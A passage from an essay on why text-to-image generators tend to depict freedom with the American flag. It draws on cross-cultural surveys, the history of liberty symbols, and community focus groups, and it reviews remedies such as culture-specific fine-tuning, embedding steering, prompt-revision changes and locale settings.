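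The students' task was also the reverse of a generator's. They saw a flag and rated how much it made them think of freedom, whereas a generator starts with the word "freedom" and has to produce an image. An American might think of freedom on seeing the flag but picture an open road on hearing the word.

### Recognising an example and thinking of it first

*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) did start from the word. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues later compared its survey of everyday situations with generated pictures. The survey covered 23 values, including freedom, and had 630 participants in Brazil, India and the UK, nearly all students. Each participant wrote about four values, and 107 people wrote about freedom.

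No single example of freedom came from at least half the participants in any of the three countries. Across all 23 values, only seven examples reached that level in Brazil, seven in the UK and none in India. Large differences between countries were also rare. In one case, 62% of Brazilians but only 3% of Indians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin as a way of protecting the environment. The Indian results are less reliable because many answers were short or hard to interpret, possibly because most of the participants were writing in a second language.

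In a second study, 427 Brazilian and 250 British students read examples of the values and chose which of six values each example fitted best. Hanel and colleagues counted an example as matched if students chose the intended value significantly more often, in the statistical sense, than the next most popular one. The Brazilians matched 94 of 138 examples and the British 110 of 137. Both groups often matched examples that people in their own country had rarely given.

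Freedom was involved in two of the five largest disagreements:

| Example | British students who chose freedom | Brazilian students who chose freedom | Brazilians' main choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling | 75% | 13% | Pleasure (84%) |
| Living your own life and not following the crowd | 83% | 1% | Self-discipline (84%) |

These figures depend partly on the six values students could choose from, but the list was the same in both countries. A picture of a lone traveller might therefore suggest freedom to a British viewer and a holiday to a Brazilian one.

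The results weaken the argument from recognition. If people can recognise examples they would never have thought of themselves, a generator could produce many different recognisable pictures instead of repeating one. However, survey participants were asked for situations, and people might agree more about symbols.

### Symbols that crossed borders

Several of the best-known symbols of liberty are older than the United States or came from elsewhere. In ancient Rome, freed slaves wore a felt cap called the *pileus*. After Brutus helped to kill Julius Caesar, he issued a coin that showed the cap between two daggers, to present the killing as a liberation. Eighteenth-century revolutionaries revived the cap, though they often confused it with the Phrygian cap, which is soft and has a tip that curls forward. American coins of the 1790s show Liberty with a cap on a pole, and Marianne, the woman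 who represents the French Republic, wears one. Marianne identifies France, but the cap no longer identifies a single country, because it also appears on the coats of arms of Argentina, Colombia and Cuba.

Americans themselves have disagreed about the cap. In the 1850s the sculptor Thomas Crawford planned to put one on his statue of Freedom for the US Capitol dome. Jefferson Davis, a slaveholder who was then Secretary of War, objected because the cap was the badge of a freed slave. Crawford gave the figure a helmet with an eagle's head instead.

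People associate the Statue of Liberty with the United States more strongly now than they did at first. The French sculptor Frédéric-Auguste Bartholdi designed it, French donors paid for it, and its formal title, *Liberty Enlightening the World*, doesn't mention the United States. But when art students in Beijing built the *Goddess of Democracy*, a torch-bearing woman, for the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square, they decided against copying the Statue of Liberty partly because a copy would have looked too pro-American.

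Broken chains and birds are easier to share across countries as symbols of freedom. A broken shackle lies at the Statue of Liberty's feet, and monuments to the end of slavery in several countries also show broken chains. In an 1823 poem, Alexander Pushkin described the Russian custom of releasing a caged bird in spring. Even these symbols can become national. Austria added a broken chain to the eagle on its coat of arms in 1945 to mark its liberation from Nazi rule, and the bald eagle has been on the Great Seal of the United States since 1782.

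If an English prompt should produce a symbol that English speakers share, a bird or a broken chain is a better choice than any flag. GPT-Image-2's images of birds being released fit that standard fairly well. But most of these examples come from Europe and the Americas, so a bird may be less universal than it seems to people who grew up with the symbol.

### When a worldwide product has one answer

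An American illustrator who draws the US flag to symbolise freedom is following her country's convention, and readers can find other illustrators who use different symbols. A generator that does the same repeats that convention for every user, and users can't tell from the picture that another symbol was possible. *Back to the Communities* cites an estimate that people generate about 34 million images a day, so even a modest skew could produce a great many images of flags.

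Some of those pictures may also end up in future training data. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) raises the concern that companies might collect the harmful pictures and captions it publishes and train new models on them. If the same happened to generated flags that people post online with the caption "freedom", generators could strengthen the convention they originally copied.

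A national default may not suit everyone in that nation either. One interviewee in the branding magazine Transform criticised British supermarket campaigns covered in Union Jacks as exclusionary. An American might likewise want a picture of freedom without the political associations a flag can have.

### What people say when a generator draws their culture

Asking people whose cultures generators often get wrong can partly answer whether anybody minds. For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. The participants suggested prompts, and each later reviewed pictures that four generators of the time had made from four or five prompts.

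Some of the prompts named no country. "A photo of a house of worship" produced Christian churches that looked American, and "Toddler in marketplace" produced several white toddlers in Western grocery stores. The participants had more to say about prompts that did name a place. A prompt about the Bangladesh Liberation War, the 1971 conflict that created the country, produced pictures of men in turbans. One Bangladeshi participant thought they looked more like an Indian army than a Bangladeshi one.

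In the closest example in these studies to the American flag standing for freedom, a generator represented one country's liberation with what looked like soldiers from another, India. Participants from Pakistan and Bangladesh complained repeatedly that India stood in for all of South Asia, and some Indian participants said that upper-caste North Indian culture stood in for India. Replacing the American flag with a "South Asian" image of freedom could therefore leave a Bangladeshi user with the same complaint.

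Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2024), in *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures*, worked with 25 Indian participants in five focus groups. The participants wrote their own prompts and watched Stable Diffusion 2.1 generate the pictures. They objected that the generator exaggerated certain features of a culture at the expense of accuracy, which the paper calls exoticism. Women appeared in sarees even when the prompt was "Indian women in Suits". "Indian people in America" still produced grassland and buildings that the participants associated with India. One participant said the pictures mostly represented "how US and UK sees us".

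They also objected to pictures that mixed regional cultures. Pictures for "Indian breakfast" put food from several parts of the country on one plate, and the dancers drawn for "Indian dance" had the posture of one classical form but ornaments that didn't belong to it. Ghosh and colleagues call this cultural misappropriation. Getting a generator to use more countries' symbols therefore carries a risk, since people may find a garbled version of their own symbol more insulting than another country's symbol.

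Participants in both studies described several kinds of harm, and some felt demeaned. In the study by Qadri and colleagues, people also spoke of having to correct foreigners' ideas about their country, and one feared that Bangladeshis who grow up abroad would lose touch with their identity. Another said that without empowering images of their culture, "we stop imagining ourselves to be what we are". But not everyone wanted generators to improve. One participant worried that mass-produced copies of traditional art would silence the people who make it, and another wondered whether it would be better to opt out altogether.

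People also disagreed about whether pictures were harmful. In the workshops for *Back to the Communities*, 34 participants from various countries discussed pictures made with Google's Gemini. One picture showed children using technology in a Congolese village. A South African participant thought it reflected everyday life in rural Africa. A British participant thought the children looked regimented, and compared such images with ones aid organisations once distributed.

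Participants in these workshops added freedom, among other values, to a list of the elements of culture that researchers might evaluate. Another participant said that web searches for freedom of expression bring up incidents in Tunisia, Algeria, Iraq or Morocco, but not a recent attack on a journalist by a white French nationalist. That was one person's impression of search results, but it suggests that showing violations of freedom mainly elsewhere is a second way to associate it with the West.

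These studies are good evidence that people can mind a great deal when a generator replaces or caricatures their culture, but they don't show how common this feeling is. Many participants were academics or worked in culture, and the researchers had asked them to look for faults. None of the three studies reports asking about the American flag as a symbol of freedom, and most of their prompts named a country or culture. A Bangladeshi who resents seeing Indian soldiers in generated images of her country's war of independence might not care what a generator draws for the single word "freedom".

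### Do such pictures change what viewers believe?

One of the more serious criticisms of the link is that it could lead people to think of freedom as American. The focus groups and workshops recorded what participants saw and feared, but they didn't measure whether the pictures changed anyone's beliefs.

Experiments with real flags come closer, and Becker and colleagues summarise several with conflicting results. In one, seeing the American flag brought aggressive ideas to mind for people who often watched the news. In another, it brought egalitarian ideas to mind and reduced nationalistic Americans' prejudice against outsiders. Seeing the German flag increased prejudice among nationalistic Germans. A flag's effect therefore seems to depend on the country, the viewer and perhaps the details of the experiment.

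These experiments mostly showed people their own flag and looked for immediate effects. They provide little evidence about the worry with image generators, which is that people abroad will repeatedly see another country's flag paired with an ideal and gradually come to accept the pairing.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found that a writing assistant's suggestions pushed people's text towards Western styles. An image generator might similarly influence someone who accepts its flag for a poster, but people can use a symbol without believing in it. Generated flags could plausibly change how people think of freedom, but this evidence doesn't establish that they do.

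### Can a generator be free of culture?

Cetinic approaches the dispute by comparing two generators from 2022 that were developed and released very differently. Stable Diffusion's developers released it openly, trained the base model on what she describes as unfiltered LAION data, and warned that it reflected the data's biases. OpenAI restricted access to DALL-E 2 at first. It had also removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data, corrected for biases that this filtering introduced, and removed pictures that occurred many times.

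OpenAI removed the duplicates because a model can memorise and reproduce a picture that appears often enough in its training data. But when a picture has many copies on the web, it is usually because the picture is famous. Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* appears on posters, T-shirts and stickers, and many pictures of these products have the words "starry night" beside them. Removing the copies also weakens the link between the words and the painting.

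Cetinic gave Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 six illustrative prompts, including "Starry night", "Dark side of the moon", "The cure" and "Magical mystery tour". Stable Diffusion preserved the cultural references, while DALL-E 2 took the words more literally. She concludes that developers face a trade-off between reducing risk and keeping what is specific to a culture.

But more literal pictures aren't free of culture. DALL-E 2 could still imitate well-known artists. Cetinic also argues that OpenAI's decisions about what to remove reflected the outlook of Western companies and research institutes, mostly in Silicon Valley. Her main example is the prompt "Songs of faith and devotion", the title of a 1993 album by Depeche Mode. Stable Diffusion produced mostly Western pictures, largely with Christian imagery, while DALL-E 2 produced mostly Eastern ones. She suggests that OpenAI had probably tried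 to reduce a Western bias, and that trying to remove a bias can reverse it instead.

Her explanation of that result is a guess. She shows a small set of pictures and doesn't count how often each tradition appeared. The two generators also differed in training data and design, as well as safety measures. OpenAI might not have intended to change how DALL-E 2 depicted religion.

The evidence better supports the broader point that these measures didn't remove national associations. Struppek and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 still tended to draw American flags when the prompt was just "a photo of a flag". Removing duplicates would still leave different photographs that contain the same flag.

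GDELT Project's *Generative Image AI* (2023), a critical blog post, also argues that efforts to remove bias reflect national concerns. It says that companies had adjusted their generators to vary the race and gender of doctors and chief executives, an issue American media had covered heavily, but had done little about other countries' national and religious symbols. As an example, it describes a prompt for an inspirational picture of Turkey, full of the nation's symbolism and history, and says the result was badly wrong. The post gives no systematic results, but the pattern it describes would be expected if developers mainly fix problems reported by their own country's press.

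Cetinic proposes giving up on a culture-free model and using generators to study the cultures they learned from. A historian could treat the flags of 2021 as evidence of what people had posted online beside the word "freedom". Removing the flags would destroy some of that evidence, much as removing duplicates weakened the link between "starry night" and Van Gogh.

Her proposal applies only if we set aside how people will use the models, so it doesn't settle what a commercial product should draw. A South African teacher using a generator wants a picture for her classroom, not a record of the web of 2021. No default is neutral, but some leave out fewer people than others. If a generator drew freedom sometimes as a flag, sometimes as a broken chain and sometimes as a queue of voters, its pictures would still reflect particular cultures, but they would include something the teacher could use.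 The American flag is a reasonable picture of freedom for some users, but it's a fault when a generator used worldwide keeps supplying it to people who never mentioned America.

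## What reduces the skew, and at what cost?

Supplying a generator with more scenes makes its pictures of an ideal much more varied. This is the only remedy that researchers have tested substantially on ideals such as success. They have tested most of the others on people, clothes, buildings or household objects. Nobody seems to have tried any of them on American flags in pictures of freedom, so their effect there can only be inferred. Several also tend to replace the old default with a new stereotype.

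### Fine-tuning on pictures from each country

Developers can adjust a finished generator by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small, carefully chosen set of pictures. In an early example, *SCoFT* (2024), Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues recruited people who had lived in China, India, Korea, Mexico or Nigeria, at least five for each country. Each person supplied 20 to 30 captioned pictures, either their own photographs or ones they had found online. The 150 to 200 pictures for each country covered subjects such as architecture, food, clothing and religion, in traditional and modern forms.

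The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on these pictures and also made use of its mistakes. For each picture from the collection, they had the original generator draw a scene with the same layout, using a prompt that named the country. Training then pulled new pictures towards the collected one and away from the generator's old version by minimising

L = max( d(x, x⁺) − λ · d(x, x⁻) + m, 0 )

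Here x is the new picture, x⁺ the collected picture, x⁻ the old version, and d the distance between two pictures' features. The weight λ controls how much the old version matters, and m is a margin. With λ = 1 and m = 0.2, the loss is 0.1 if the new picture is 0.5 from the collected one and 0.6 from the old one. If training changes those distances to 0.3 and 0.7, the loss falls to zero and no longer changes the model.

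In a survey, 51 people from the five countries ranked pictures made by four versions of the generator from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). For how well the pictures represented their culture, the original Stable Diffusion averaged 3.07 and the full method 1.84. For offensiveness, they averaged 3.07 and 1.78. Participants in four countries ranked the full method first, but those in India preferred a version without the step that pushes pictures away from the old ones.

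With so few training pictures, a generator can start to copy them. Liu and colleagues reduced this by also using vaguer, machine-written captions for the same pictures, so that the generator didn't tie each picture to one exact description.

The main objection is that the method targets prompts that name a country. The researchers wanted accurate pictures for those prompts and varied pictures for prompts that name no country, but they say their approach focuses on the first goal. They show more varied results for "a photo of a person" only as an example. A generator could learn to draw Nigerian streets much better and still draw an American flag for "freedom". The collection also has no category for abstract ideas.

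### Strengthening associations the generator already has

More recent work suggests that generators often encode more about a culture than their pictures show. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Where Culture Fades*, using prompts in 15 languages for everyday things, such as a silver milk jug. They ran each prompt through two multilingual generators, AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion, with and without a description of the cultural style. Vision-language models then labelled each picture as one of 15 cultures or "unrecognisable".

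| Method | AltDiffusion | PEA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Object alone | 23.1% | 21.7% |
| Object alone, with relevant units amplified | 30.1% | 33.9% |
| Object alone, after fine-tuning one layer | 32.7% | 36.6% |
| Object with a description of the cultural style | 44.4% | 35.6% |

The second and third rows show the two remedies. To develop them, the researchers first found the layer of the text encoder where cultural descriptions made the most difference. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find a few units in that layer that responded strongly to such descriptions. Switching these units off in PEA-Diffusion cut its score on prompts with a cultural description from 35.6% to 7.7%, close to the 6% expected from guessing. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units lowered it only to 33.0%.

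The first remedy multiplies the activity of these units by 1 + λ while the generator runs, and needs no retraining. The second trains a small addition to the layer and leaves everything else unchanged. In PEA-Diffusion, both remedies worked about as well as describing the culture in the prompt. In AltDiffusion, the description worked considerably better than either remedy, so someone who knows which culture they want may gain little from changing the model.

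Pictures also score higher on the test when their culture is easy to recognise. As λ rises, the pictures move closer to what Shi and colleagues call the prototypical features of the culture. A milk jug covered in national motifs would score well even if hardly anybody in that country owned one. The researchers had annotators reject stereotypes when assembling the reference pictures, but a correct guess about a new picture's culture doesn't show that the picture avoids them.

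None of the 15 languages is English, so the results don't directly show what the English word "freedom" produces. In other languages, the method might replace the American flag with a different national symbol. That could suit some users, but it would still tie freedom to a nation.

### Training a judge of cultural fit

Developers could also train the generator to produce pictures that an automatic judge scores highly. Chang and Chen propose their judge for this purpose. It scores a picture in 0.21 seconds, about ten times faster than judges that write out an answer, which matters because the training requires a great many scores. They report how often the judge agrees with people, but not how training on its scores changes a generator.

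The judge checks pictures of family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and festivals for details that people may expect even if the prompt doesn't mention them, such as a sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. This works when the prompt establishes a cultural setting, but the single word "freedom" doesn't, so the judge would have no particular culture to compare the picture with.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes an automated judge that scores images by what a community wants to see. Three disability organisations took part, one for blind and partially sighted people in Kenya and two for people of short stature, in Kenya and the United States. The researchers started with a library of 400 photographs that each community had chosen to show how it wished to appear. They generated pictures from the descriptions of a sample of these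 photographs, and a representative of each community rated the pictures from 1 to 5. They then trained a separate model for each community to predict its ratings.

The resulting models' scores matched the communities' ratings significantly better than standard automatic measures did. Developers could use the models to filter training pictures or a generator's output. The approach can also reflect preferences that a check for errors would miss. For example, the Kenyan organisation for blind people wanted pictures of blind students in education and careers, partly to counter the belief that educating them is pointless.

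The drawback is that every community needs its own library, ratings and model. The researchers aimed for 300 ratings from each, and the model was unreliable for a community that provided fewer. They also relied on one representative per community, who had first worked with members to reach a shared view. It's harder to see who could represent a shared view of freedom, because people within one country associate it with very different situations.

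### Supplying other scenes during generation

De Rosa Palmini and colleagues tried to make pictures of values more varied without retraining the generators. They chose the 20 values that three open models had drawn most narrowly. For each value, a language model received the original prompt, the scenes the generator usually drew, and lists of possible settings, social groupings, activities and signs of social status. It wrote 20 scenes that combined items from these lists in ways the generator had underused. One scene for the value "success" was "a group of people of different ages celebrating at home".

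The researchers introduced each scene in two ways. The first simply added it to the end of the prompt. The second, embedding steering, left the prompt's words as they were and changed the embeddings that the image model receives:

ĉ = c + λ · M ⊙ (a − e)

Here c is the sequence of embeddings for the original prompt, a is the sequence for the added scene, and e is the sequence for an empty prompt. The difference a − e represents what the scene adds. A short prompt leaves many of the text encoder's positions unused. M is 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies position by position, so the scene is added only at the unused positions, with a strength set by λ.

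Each generator uses the altered embeddings for either the first 40% or the first 60% of its steps, while the overall composition is forming. Stable Diffusion and Qwen-Image then return to the original embeddings for the details, and FLUX.2 alternates between the original and altered embeddings.

For each value and method, the researchers generated two pictures from each of the 20 scenes and added ten from the original prompt. The table shows the effective number of prototypes in each set of 50 pictures and an automatic score for how attractive the pictures are.

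| Generator | Measure | Original prompt | Scene added to prompt | Embedding steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | Effective prototypes | 3.30 | 18.7 | 21.5 |
| FLUX.2 | Aesthetic score | 6.12 | 6.10 | 6.08 |
| Qwen-Image | Effective prototypes | 3.48 | 25.0 | 22.1 |
| Qwen-Image | Aesthetic score | 6.18 | 6.17 | 6.17 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Effective prototypes | 7.64 | 17.3 | 22.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Aesthetic score | 5.41 | 4.04 | 4.12 |

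Much of the increase comes from supplying 20 different scenes. If a generator draws each scene twice, each scene forms its own prototype, and the ten ordinary pictures all show one further scene, the effective number is 1/(0.2² + 20 × 0.04²), or about 14. If the ordinary pictures are instead divided about evenly among three further scenes, it is about 22. Both of FLUX.2's results lie within this range. They show that the generator can draw the scenes it is given, but not that its default has become broader. Without the added scenes, it would again draw "a successful person" as a man in a suit.

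The figures for the original prompts also seem to be averages over all 70 values, while the other figures cover only the 20 narrowest. If so, the increase for those 20 was probably larger than the table shows.

Stable Diffusion's images became more varied, but their aesthetic score fell. Automatic aesthetic scores favour some kinds of image over others, so some of the fall could reflect a change from polished offices to ordinary homes. But the other two generators' scores barely changed when they drew scenes written in the same way, which makes a real loss of quality more likely.

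Old associations can also survive the added scene. Steering Stable Diffusion's "a successful person" towards time with family, time with friends or teaching often still produced people in suits. Prompts for those scenes alone didn't produce such clear signs of formality. In FLUX.2, formal and elite details seemed to persist more often when the scene was added to the prompt than with embedding steering. These observations come from looking at example images, without counting how often the details appeared. If an American flag were as persistent as the suit, a generator asked to depict freedom might draw a released bird and still put a flag behind it.

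The experiment didn't target national symbols, and the lists given to the language model contained no countries, so every picture of a family celebrating at home could still be set in the United States. Adapting the method to freedom would require adding symbols or places to the options, such as a broken chain, a queue of voters, and flags from several countries. The new range would then depend on the person or language model that wrote those options. Embedding steering also requires access to the model's internals, while anyone can add a scene to a prompt.

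### Changing how the product rewrites prompts

Many commercial products add detail to users' prompts, so a company could change what its product adds without retraining the image model. This looks promising where the added detail introduces clichés, as the WORLDVIEW audit found when users named a country. For example, a developer could test for unrequested flags and instruct the language model that revises prompts not to add them.

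Changing the revisions would solve only part of the problem. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* found that, depending on the system, 33% to 46% of the words most distinctive of a country in picture descriptions were already distinctive in the revised prompts. The rest must have come from a later stage, such as the image model or the model that described the pictures. The researchers consider removing stereotypes from revised prompts necessary but not sufficient for fair representation, and they leave open how well changing the revisions would work.

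Outside audits also depend on the companies' cooperation. The WORLDVIEW team planned to include a system from xAI but dropped it after the company withdrew access to its revised prompts.

A small test shows how skew can enter both when the prompt is revised and when the image is generated. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, gave DALL-E 3 the prompt "a successful person" 20 times. A typical revised prompt described a tailored suit and an office with a city view. None of the revised prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, yet every picture appeared to show a young white man. A company could have removed the suit and office by changing how prompts were revised, but the image model added the apparent ethnicity, gender and age.

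The same could happen with flags. Removing the word "American" from revised prompts would not help if the image model drew most flags as American anyway. The language model would have to specify other flags or choose a different symbol.

### When added diversity is wrong

DALL-E 3 also seemed to add an instruction for diversity to some prompts. In tests by Baum and Villasenor, it could change "a group of rich people" to "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", but it typically added no mention of diversity to "rich people". Even with "a group of" in the prompt, slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed people with a range of skin tones. A similar instruction for pictures of freedom could be just as sensitive to wording, working for "freedom" but not for "liberty".

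Adding diversity can also make pictures historically inaccurate. In early 2024, users showed that Google's Gemini was drawing racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. A Google executive acknowledged in February that some of the pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive", and the company temporarily stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Meta's image generator drew criticism for similar pictures of the American Founding Fathers. DALL-E 2's mostly Eastern pictures for "Songs of faith and devotion" may have been another overcorrection.

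Despite these cases, variety may still be appropriate when a prompt leaves the setting open, as "freedom" does. A prompt for German soldiers from the 1940s specifies a historical setting. Baum and Villasenor make a similar distinction, saying that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should reflect the people who live there. A rule that varied the flags for "freedom" would need an exception for "Americans celebrating freedom in 1776". The language model would have to recognise that exception from the wording, and Gemini's failure suggests that a product can get even obvious cases wrong.

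### Naming what you want

Users can also name the culture or symbol they want. Someone who wants freedom shown as South Africans voting in 1994 can ask for that, so the generator doesn't have to infer which image would suit her. But this works only if she knows that the default is one of several options and the generator can draw her choice accurately.

In *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, de Groote and Riccio describe several difficulties that ten artists had with this approach. The artists chose subjects they expected Stable Diffusion 3 to stereotype or censor, then generated up to ten pictures each while explaining their thinking aloud. All the subjects were people or concrete scenes, such as a café owner, a Māori woman and a landscape in southern Italy.

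More detailed prompts sometimes helped. One artist expected southern Italy to come out looking like Tuscany, so he described wind farms, a few houses, distant mountains and humid heat. This avoided the cliché that a simpler prompt had produced. Another artist found that the word "kimono" led to anime-style pictures even when she asked for realism. Replacing it with "Japanese traditional ethnic costume" gave her a realistic picture, but she thought the girl in it looked Chinese or Vietnamese.

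Naming a nationality could also change parts of the image the artist hadn't mentioned. When one artist added "Japanese" to a prompt for a woman researching AI in an office, it became dark outside the window. She connected this with a stereotype about overwork in Japan. When another artist varied the description of a tired café owner, the blonde women tended to smile and pose, while the Gambian and Latin American women looked serious and absorbed in their work. de Groote and Riccio call such effects "secondary biases".

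Telling the generator what to leave out was unreliable. One artist tried "No white person", "No glasses" and "No pretty face", but those features remained. Another kept getting shirtless, muscular men when he asked for a gay man, even after writing "fully clothed". He got a clothed man by setting the scene in the mountains in winter. Similarly, a user who wants a picture of freedom without an American flag might do better to describe a scene where a flag is unlikely than to write "no flag".

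These findings come from a few pictures by one model on a third-party website. Each attempt generated a new image, so chance could explain some of the changes, including the darkness outside the Japanese office. The study is better evidence of how much work users may have to do. One artist avoided naming a religious figure because he feared the generator would produce something disrespectful.

### Choosing symbols by location

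A product can try to save the user this work by adapting pictures to a locale, a combination of language and region. Adobe's image generator, Firefly, lets software developers set the locale. If they don't, Firefly chooses one using the user's profile and browser language, and defaults to US English if that fails, according to Adobe's undated guide *Terminology*.

Choosing imagery based on a user's browser language or location could reduce an American default for some users, but these are weak clues to what they want. A South African teacher whose browser is set to US English might still get American pictures, and someone in the Netherlands might be designing a poster for a Brazilian school.

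Some Firefly users got national symbols they hadn't asked for. In *P: Union Jack appearing in images* (2023), a thread on Adobe's user forum, one person reported that the British flag appeared whenever they generated an image. In the same thread, a user in the Netherlands said they got tulips, windmills and Dutch flags for "People working together". They found it "a bit creepy" and said that living in the country didn't mean they wanted such pictures.

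A Spanish-speaking user made a different complaint in *P: Regional bias in images* (2024), that Firefly kept placing their pictures in the countryside even when they asked for a city. When they asked for a full theatre, it produced an empty one in the Andes or the countryside. The user objected that not everybody in their country lives in rural areas.

These complaints don't show how common the problem was, because people who are happy with localised pictures have little reason to post on a forum. They also date from 2023 and 2024, and Adobe may have changed the system since. But they are unusually direct examples of what can go wrong. A product that replaced the American flag with the user's own would still link an ideal with a nation, and it would guess which nation from the user's apparent location.

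In February 2024, a contributor to the Union Jack thread suggested letting users choose a country, region or culture, with their apparent location as the default. A visible setting would at least show users that there is a default and let them change it. An option for no national symbols would also be useful, since someone who rejects the Dutch flag may not want another flag in its place.

### Asking the user or showing alternatives

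A generator built into a chatbot could ask what the user means by freedom before drawing. The answer might be release from prison, the right to vote or a holiday without work, and these call for different pictures. It could also ask whether the picture is for a particular country. None of the studies here tested this on abstract ideals. Asking would add a step for people who wanted a quick picture, and a list of suggested answers could be biased too if the first option were always the American flag.

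Participants in *Back to the Communities* suggested showing pictures from several cultural settings when a prompt is ambiguous. Users could then choose without explaining themselves, and would see that other depictions are possible. But showing four pictures takes more computing power than showing one, and generating more from the same prompt may not give users a real choice. If a generator draws a bird in 90% of its pictures of freedom, all four will show birds about 66% of the time.

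The product would therefore need to choose different scenes deliberately, much as the steering experiment did. Users could still ask for the American flag by name.
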